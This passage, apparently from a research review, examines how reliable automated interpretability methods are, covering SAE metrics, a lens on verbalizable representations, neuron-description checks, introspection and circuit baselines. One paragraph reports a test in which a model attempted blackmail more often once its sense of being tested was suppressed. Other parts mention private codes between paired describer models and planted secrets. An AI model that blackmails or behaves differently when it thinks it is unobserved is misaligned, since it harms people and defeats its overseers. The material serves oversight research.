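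A rise of about 0.1 in the loss is significant because developers use huge amounts of compute to lower it by that much. In an older discussion, Lucius Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. He warned that a common score, "loss recovered", hides this because it compares the SAE with a model whose activations have been set to zero. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE has 3, and the model with zeroed activations has 13. The SAE recovers 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, although the model has become much worse. Others agreed about the problem but noted that converting loss into compute is difficult and that a lossy SAE can still be useful.

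Bushnaq's other argument would apply even to a perfect SAE. A model could have directions for 1,000 animals, all within a space of 50 attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use size, whether the subject is an animal or a house. A researcher can write the activation as a list of animals or as a list of attributes. Either list reconstructs it completely, so adding the two would count everything twice. But in a diagram built from animals, a simple circuit that uses size needs up to 1,000 connections, and a diagram built from attributes similarly complicates the circuits for elephants.

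A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that some circuits respond to those combinations, so a person who ignores the combinations won't understand the circuits. He suggests finding the circuits before the features, by breaking the model's weights into simple pieces and checking which directions each piece reads and writes. It is still unclear whether real models work like his example. If they do, no single dictionary can cover a model well, however accurately it rebuilds the activations.

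### The part a model can put into words

A describer outputs words, so it matters how much of a model's computation relates to words. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They looked for the representations that a model can report and examined what else the model uses them for.

They measured how a small change to an activation h affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

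J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

The *Jacobian lens* multiplies an activation by J, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to choose its output, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. The lens needs no describer, because everything comes from the subject model's own weights.

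The lens assigns each word a direction in activation space. In the middle layers, typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance.

This small part mattered a great deal for reasoning. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's "spider" component for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the answer matching the new component 70% of the time.

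To test whether any direction that represents a spider would have worked equally well, the researchers computed directions for the hidden steps without using the lens, then split each one into the part the lens could express and the rest. The expressible part held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the expressible part from changing in response.

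Many other tasks don't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of each line's length. No numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked about the length.

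Suppressing the ten most active directions at each token also affected some tasks more than others. The strongest suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage. It also did better on maths problems when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it did not have to hold the intermediate steps internally.

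Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a few items at a time available to many processes and does most of its work automatically. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that Anthropic changed the study while still working on it, partly in response to their questions.

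The results are fairly encouraging for automatic description, since the reportable part includes much of what an auditor would want to read. In a blackmail test, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". With the directions for such words removed, Sonnet 4.5 openly called the situation a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. However, the researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour might run automatically, without passing through the reportable part.

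Words can express more than 10% of a model's computation. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token. More importantly, people can describe things that the model can't report. SAE features outside the reportable part mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, and a phrase like "tracks the length of the line" describes one of these jobs well. Circuits can also cover automatic processing. For example, the circuit that closes Python lists averages a signal over the text, and a person can explain that in a sentence once someone has found the circuit.

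### Arithmetic without written steps

Mental arithmetic tests descriptions more strictly because the intermediate values are either present or absent. In an informal experiment, researchers had open models answer school competition problems without written working, then used the released natural language autoencoders to describe the activation just before the answer. The descriptions often identified the type of problem but rarely gave a coherent route to the answer.

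In one of the best examples, Gemma had to find the slope of a line through two points, and the description mentioned the right formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. But the verbalizer could have recovered just the problem from the activation and done the calculation itself. Mistakes were even harder to explain. Only two of 763 descriptions of wrong answers pointed fairly clearly to a particular error.

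The researchers also selected 65 wrong answers that looked correctable. They edited the apparent mistake out of each description and used the difference between the original and edited versions to steer the model, as Anthropic had done with "rabbit" and "mouse". This corrected 11 answers, but steering with the edit from a different problem corrected 10, so the descriptions had probably not identified what went wrong.

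Words may still be able to express the steps. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Opus is a much stronger model and the sum is easier than many of the competition problems, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the autoencoders failed more because of the describers, or because the weaker models had computed so little, than because of language itself. The lens may also capture numbers poorly. In a separate test that swapped concepts, number words were among the least reliable, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model calculates outside the reportable part or represents numbers in a form that the lens doesn't match.

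## Checking descriptions and trusting the describer

In the arithmetic experiment, edits taken from unrelated problems corrected almost as many wrong answers as edits to the right description. A check is informative only if a false description would do worse on it. Many of the usual checks catch only some kinds of mistakes.

### What each check can rule out

| Check | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
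|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations on new text | A description that fits only the excerpts the describer read | A description of something that usually accompanies the real trigger |
| Predicting the result of an intervention | A description of a part that has no effect on the output | An account that predicts the right result for the wrong reason |
| Recovering a planted fact | A describer that answers only from general knowledge or the visible text | A describer that works only on planted facts |
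| Agreeing with a second method | A mistake that only one method makes | A mistake that both methods make |

Researchers often plant facts in models because they then know the right answer, which they rarely do otherwise. Torrielli and colleagues trained 40 models with secret words to check, for example, whether answers an oracle gave with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

But a describer's success means little without a comparison to a simpler method on the same secrets. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an activation oracle scored 0.79 on average at recovering secret words. A method that looked up similar activations in a stored collection, with no training, scored 0.73, and SAE features scored 0.51. Most of the oracle's success on this test therefore didn't require training a describer.

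An oracle's failure to find a secret also needs a comparison, because the secret might not be in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva used probes to confirm that their models represented the secret word before attributing the failure to the oracle.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well interpretability methods recover a planted behaviour depends strongly on how the model was trained to have it. Its oracle tests gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after that training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of difference and recovered the planted secret word from most of its models. These results are useful to a developer, who has both versions of the model, but an outside auditor may have only the finished one.

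### Labels that predict firing but not effects

OpenAI's 2023 neuron descriptions provide the clearest case of a description passing one check and failing another. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses an example to show how a bad description can get a perfect simulator score.

OpenAI scored each description on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the simulator will make a mistake only if "2001" appears in the test text. If a fraction n of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

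1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n.

With n at 0.1%, that is about 0.5%, so the description would get away with its mistake 99.5% of the time.

To catch such mistakes, the researchers wrote tests based on the descriptions. They took 300 descriptions with simulator scores of at least 0.8 and had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each one should cover. They put these into sentences and also collected text on which each neuron fired. The neurons fired on only 64% of the words their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the words on which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

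Among these 300 descriptions, the simulator score was almost unrelated to accuracy on the new test, with a correlation of −0.1. (All of them had high scores to begin with, which makes a strong correlation less likely.)

The causal test was harder still. A model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a group of neurons carries the year, then giving those neurons the activations they had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers tried such swaps for numbers, verbs, times and places, using the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions of each concept. On most tasks, swapping these neurons changed the answer about as often as swapping random ones. Only the descriptions about numbers did better than chance.

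Some neurons did carry the concepts. When the researchers ignored the descriptions and chose neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words, the swaps worked far more often, though this method had an unfair advantage because it used the test prompts to choose the neurons. The researchers also found no neuron that could change an answer by itself, so a description might be right about when a neuron fires even if swapping that neuron does nothing. Still, anyone who had used these descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would have done about as well by choosing at random.

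Newer descriptions score better, but researchers have mostly tested how well they predict when neurons fire. Vague wording can also make a description hard to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". "Pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings, so a generous reader will count almost any result as a success. The researchers suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, though using one would give up much of the appeal of plain language.

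### High scores from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined the usual scores for a network that has learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained SAEs on the activations and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe the features.

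For the largest model, descriptions of the random network's features scored about as well as descriptions of the trained network's features. The gap was wider for small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control condition where a word got a different random input vector each time it appeared.

The descriptions of the random network can be correct. Even a random network passes along some information about which word it has just read, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on one particular word, and a describer can label it correctly. The label then describes the text, not anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differ in how many different words activate a feature. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas.

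Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made the SAE partly random. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic description, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of whether single features match known concepts, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

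On a test that uses features to edit specific facts in the model, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. This suggests that an intervention isn't always a better check than a prediction, so interventions need baselines too.

Calling these SAEs "random" understates how much they had learned. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of size 0.6, which is three-quarters as large as the random part. But the team also tried SAEs with fixed random directions, and these were still competitive. A reported description score of 0.90 is much easier to interpret when readers know that a half-random method gets 0.87.

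### Several solutions with the same score

These results are examples of a general problem, underdetermination. If several solutions do equally well on a training objective, which one training finds depends on something else, such as which is easiest to learn. Contrast-consistent search is a pure case, since any yes-or-no feature can minimize its loss.

Objectives that reward reconstruction have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. You could not tell them apart by their reconstruction scores. The features the SAEs found were nearly all common ones, which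 limits their use for finding rare and dangerous behaviour.

With natural language autoencoders, the text only has to help the reconstructor identify the activation. Denamganaï reports that in an early system of this type, Chalnev could use a description to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes classified the same activations better.

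One remedy is to reward the describer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, which Dingeto tried in two ways. Both raised the training score, but a separate check of each claim showed no improvement. The describer seems to have changed how it packed claims into sentences. It was more useful to judge the claims with an independent reconstructor that hadn't trained alongside the describer. In artificial settings, the original reconstructor depended on between 53% and 89% of the claims in slots where the pair had developed a private code. The independent reconstructor depended on between 8% and 23% of them, while still using the true claims.

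Question-answering objectives reward right answers, which a describer can often get by text inversion or from its own knowledge. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied this using questions with exact numerical answers. They trained small language models to report one of their own internal values, such as a neuron's activation at a certain word. The reports were very accurate on ordinary text.

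The researchers then replaced the neuron's activation with a different value while the model was reading. If the model was reporting the activation directly, it should have given the new value. For neurons in early layers close to the question, the reports tracked the new value, with correlations as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers at earlier words, the reports were no better than chance. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that usually accompany it.

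Tang and colleagues fixed most of this by making such replacements during training as well. The loss became roughly

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values),

plus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The new reports followed the replaced values and remained accurate on ordinary text. They also held up better on unfamiliar material, such as Bengali text after training on English. This is good evidence for Steinhardt's view that describers should train on experiments. However, the training didn't carry over to neurons or layers that the models hadn't practised on, and a number is much easier to check than a sentence about a model's goals.

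### Does a model describe itself best?

Most trained describers start as a copy of the subject model, though it isn't obvious that they should. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The researchers trained several describers on existing labels for SAE features of the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B, inserting each feature's direction into the describer as if it were a word. They then had the describers describe whole activations, which none had been trained on.

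The table gives simulator scores multiplied by 100. A model with a different internal size needs an extra layer, called a projection, to convert the activations. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried a random projection and one they had first trained to match the two models' activations.

| Describer | Similarity of its activations to the subject's | Score on full activations |
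|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject itself | Identical at the start | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 21% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | Not reported | 12.6 |
| No describer, only the label of the most similar training feature | Not applicable | 38.9 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is much more capable, but even with the aligned projection it did worse than copying the nearest label. Self-description also needed little data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on full activations. Qwen reached 46% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

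Li and colleagues interpret this as *privileged access*, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a simpler explanation is enough. A model already works with activations in its own format, while another model has to learn to translate them. They attribute the advantage to architecture and don't see it as evidence that models can examine themselves.

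The table mostly supports them. Llama-3-8B did as well as the subject model, within the margin of error, despite being a different model. Aligning the projection nearly tripled the larger model's score without giving it any self-knowledge. Li and colleagues also report that descriptions are better when activations are more similar, so the two teams disagree more about how to label the data than about the data itself.

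The translation argument doesn't explain everything. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, the subject model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and the describer had to predict what the subject would answer without the hint. The describer saw only text, so it had no foreign activations to translate. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers correctly 83% of the time, while Llama predicted Qwen's correctly 58% of the time. Llama was also better at predicting itself (64%) than Qwen was at predicting Llama (57%), so Qwen's greater ability can't fully explain the gap.

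A model could do this by working out what it would answer without the hint, which Singh and colleagues call self-simulation. They accept that self-simulation gives a model an advantage over outsiders, but reserve the word "introspection" for a model that represents its own internal states as such.

Experiments by Singh and colleagues show how easily researchers can mistake something else for introspection. In one published test, models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better. In another, researchers added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought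 in 49% of these cases, but in only 11% of the cases with a real injection.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting what they would do next than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain their behaviour kept track of it as it changed, even though the training labels stayed the same. Both papers concern behaviour, and a model can be good at predicting its own behaviour without being able to say what an activation represents.

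For someone who just wants accurate descriptions, the dispute matters less than it seems to. A good choice is a describer whose activations resemble the subject's, though such a describer may not be using the subject's activations. In a third test, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how activation patching would change its own output, and it was exactly right 64% of the time. When they trained it without the patched activation, it was still right 60% of the time.

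### Shared blind spots and machine graders

A copy of the subject model is the most accurate describer but also the least independent. If the subject doesn't distinguish between two ideas, its copy may well give them the same description. Barez and colleagues point out that a model explaining itself is hard to distinguish in practice from a separate describer, because so many describers are fine-tuned from their subjects. Optimizing a model against a describer can also make the describer's reports misleading.

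One safeguard is to use small, specialised describers, which should be less able to deceive. Li and colleagues found that a small describer can outperform a large one, but the small describers that did so were the subject model itself and its close relatives, which are the most likely to share its blind spots. In Transluce's neuron pipeline, the subject, the cheapest describer and the simulator that scored the descriptions all came from the same Llama model. A sensible compromise might be to have a close relative write the descriptions and an unrelated model test them.

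Advocates also point out that simulator scores depend on real activations, so a describer can't earn a high score by sounding convincing. This is a strength, because an invented description will usually predict the wrong activations. However, the random networks had real activations too, and so did the neurons that fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The score depends on which activations the test includes, and it doesn't measure whether those activations matter.

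Free-text answers are harder to score this way, so language models often grade them. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare new descriptions with existing labels, then had one person judge 100 pairs of results. The person and the model agreed exactly on which description was better in 64 cases and chose opposite ones in only 3. The paper's main figure, 81% agreement, includes partial credit for near misses, such as when the person called a tie and the model slightly preferred one description.

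The team also read 100 descriptions that the grader had scored zero. Only about 27% were clear mistakes by the describer. In 43.5% the existing label was wrong, in 11% the grader made a mistake, and the rest concerned features that fire too rarely to describe well. One feature with a wrong label fires on phrases like "rather than". Its label was about computational terms, but the describer correctly wrote that it indicates comparisons or contrasts. The grading was therefore too harsh on this sample. But the researchers looked only at zeros, so this check doesn't show how many bad descriptions got high scores.

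Graders can be too generous when a description is vague. *The Model Organism Lottery* used two grading prompts, one that accepted any answer on the right topic and a stricter one that required details, and averaged the results in most of its tests. The same language model graded with both prompts, so using two doesn't protect against that model's biases. Bauer and colleagues found that judging vagueness reliably takes careful prompts and checks by hand.

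Checking by hand works well for simple questions. People who reviewed the test sentences for OpenAI's neuron descriptions found that more than 95% were valid, and that most of the errors involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly. Hand checks are less useful for finding rare mistakes. If one description in 100 is badly wrong, a person who checks 100 at random has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing none of the bad ones. If one in 1,000 is, the chance is 90%. People also need something to compare a description with. They can read the texts on which a neuron fires, but they have no such texts for a claim that a model suspects it is being tested.

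Li and colleagues recommend that people always check a model's account of itself against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. That is good advice, but it means describers can't yet replace those methods where a replacement is most needed.

### The same questions about circuits

A circuit has an initial advantage over a natural-language description because it names parts that a sceptic can switch off. Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas example as the best available standard. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation predicted this answer, and the test did not assume the explanation was right.

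Even this test has a weakness, because the features came from a replacement model. That model counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, but two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Šekrst and Geld compare this to studying a laboratory animal to learn about another species. They think the problem is smaller here because the researchers observed the result in the original model. If the replacement had misrepresented the computation, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared.

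Underdetermination affects hand-built circuits as well. For the indirect-object task, a circuit with half the heads was about as faithful as the full one. One search even found a 30-node circuit for a nonsense task, which is the nearest equivalent to a random-network baseline. That result should make people wary of any small circuit reported with only an accuracy figure. Circuit researchers have sometimes used such baselines, for example by comparing the indirect-object circuit with random subnetworks, but their results would be much easier to judge if every new circuit had to beat a standard set of baselines.

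Circuit analysis also requires trusting people to choose the task, the baseline and the labels. Labels are descriptions too, and can fail in the same ways. A person who knows that Dallas is in Texas will look for a "Texas" group in the graph, and so will a colleague who repeats the analysis. But that colleague can at least see which heads or neurons the label refers to and try to prove it wrong. An activation oracle's answer usually doesn't identify any heads or neurons, so a person who doubts it first has to work out what to test.
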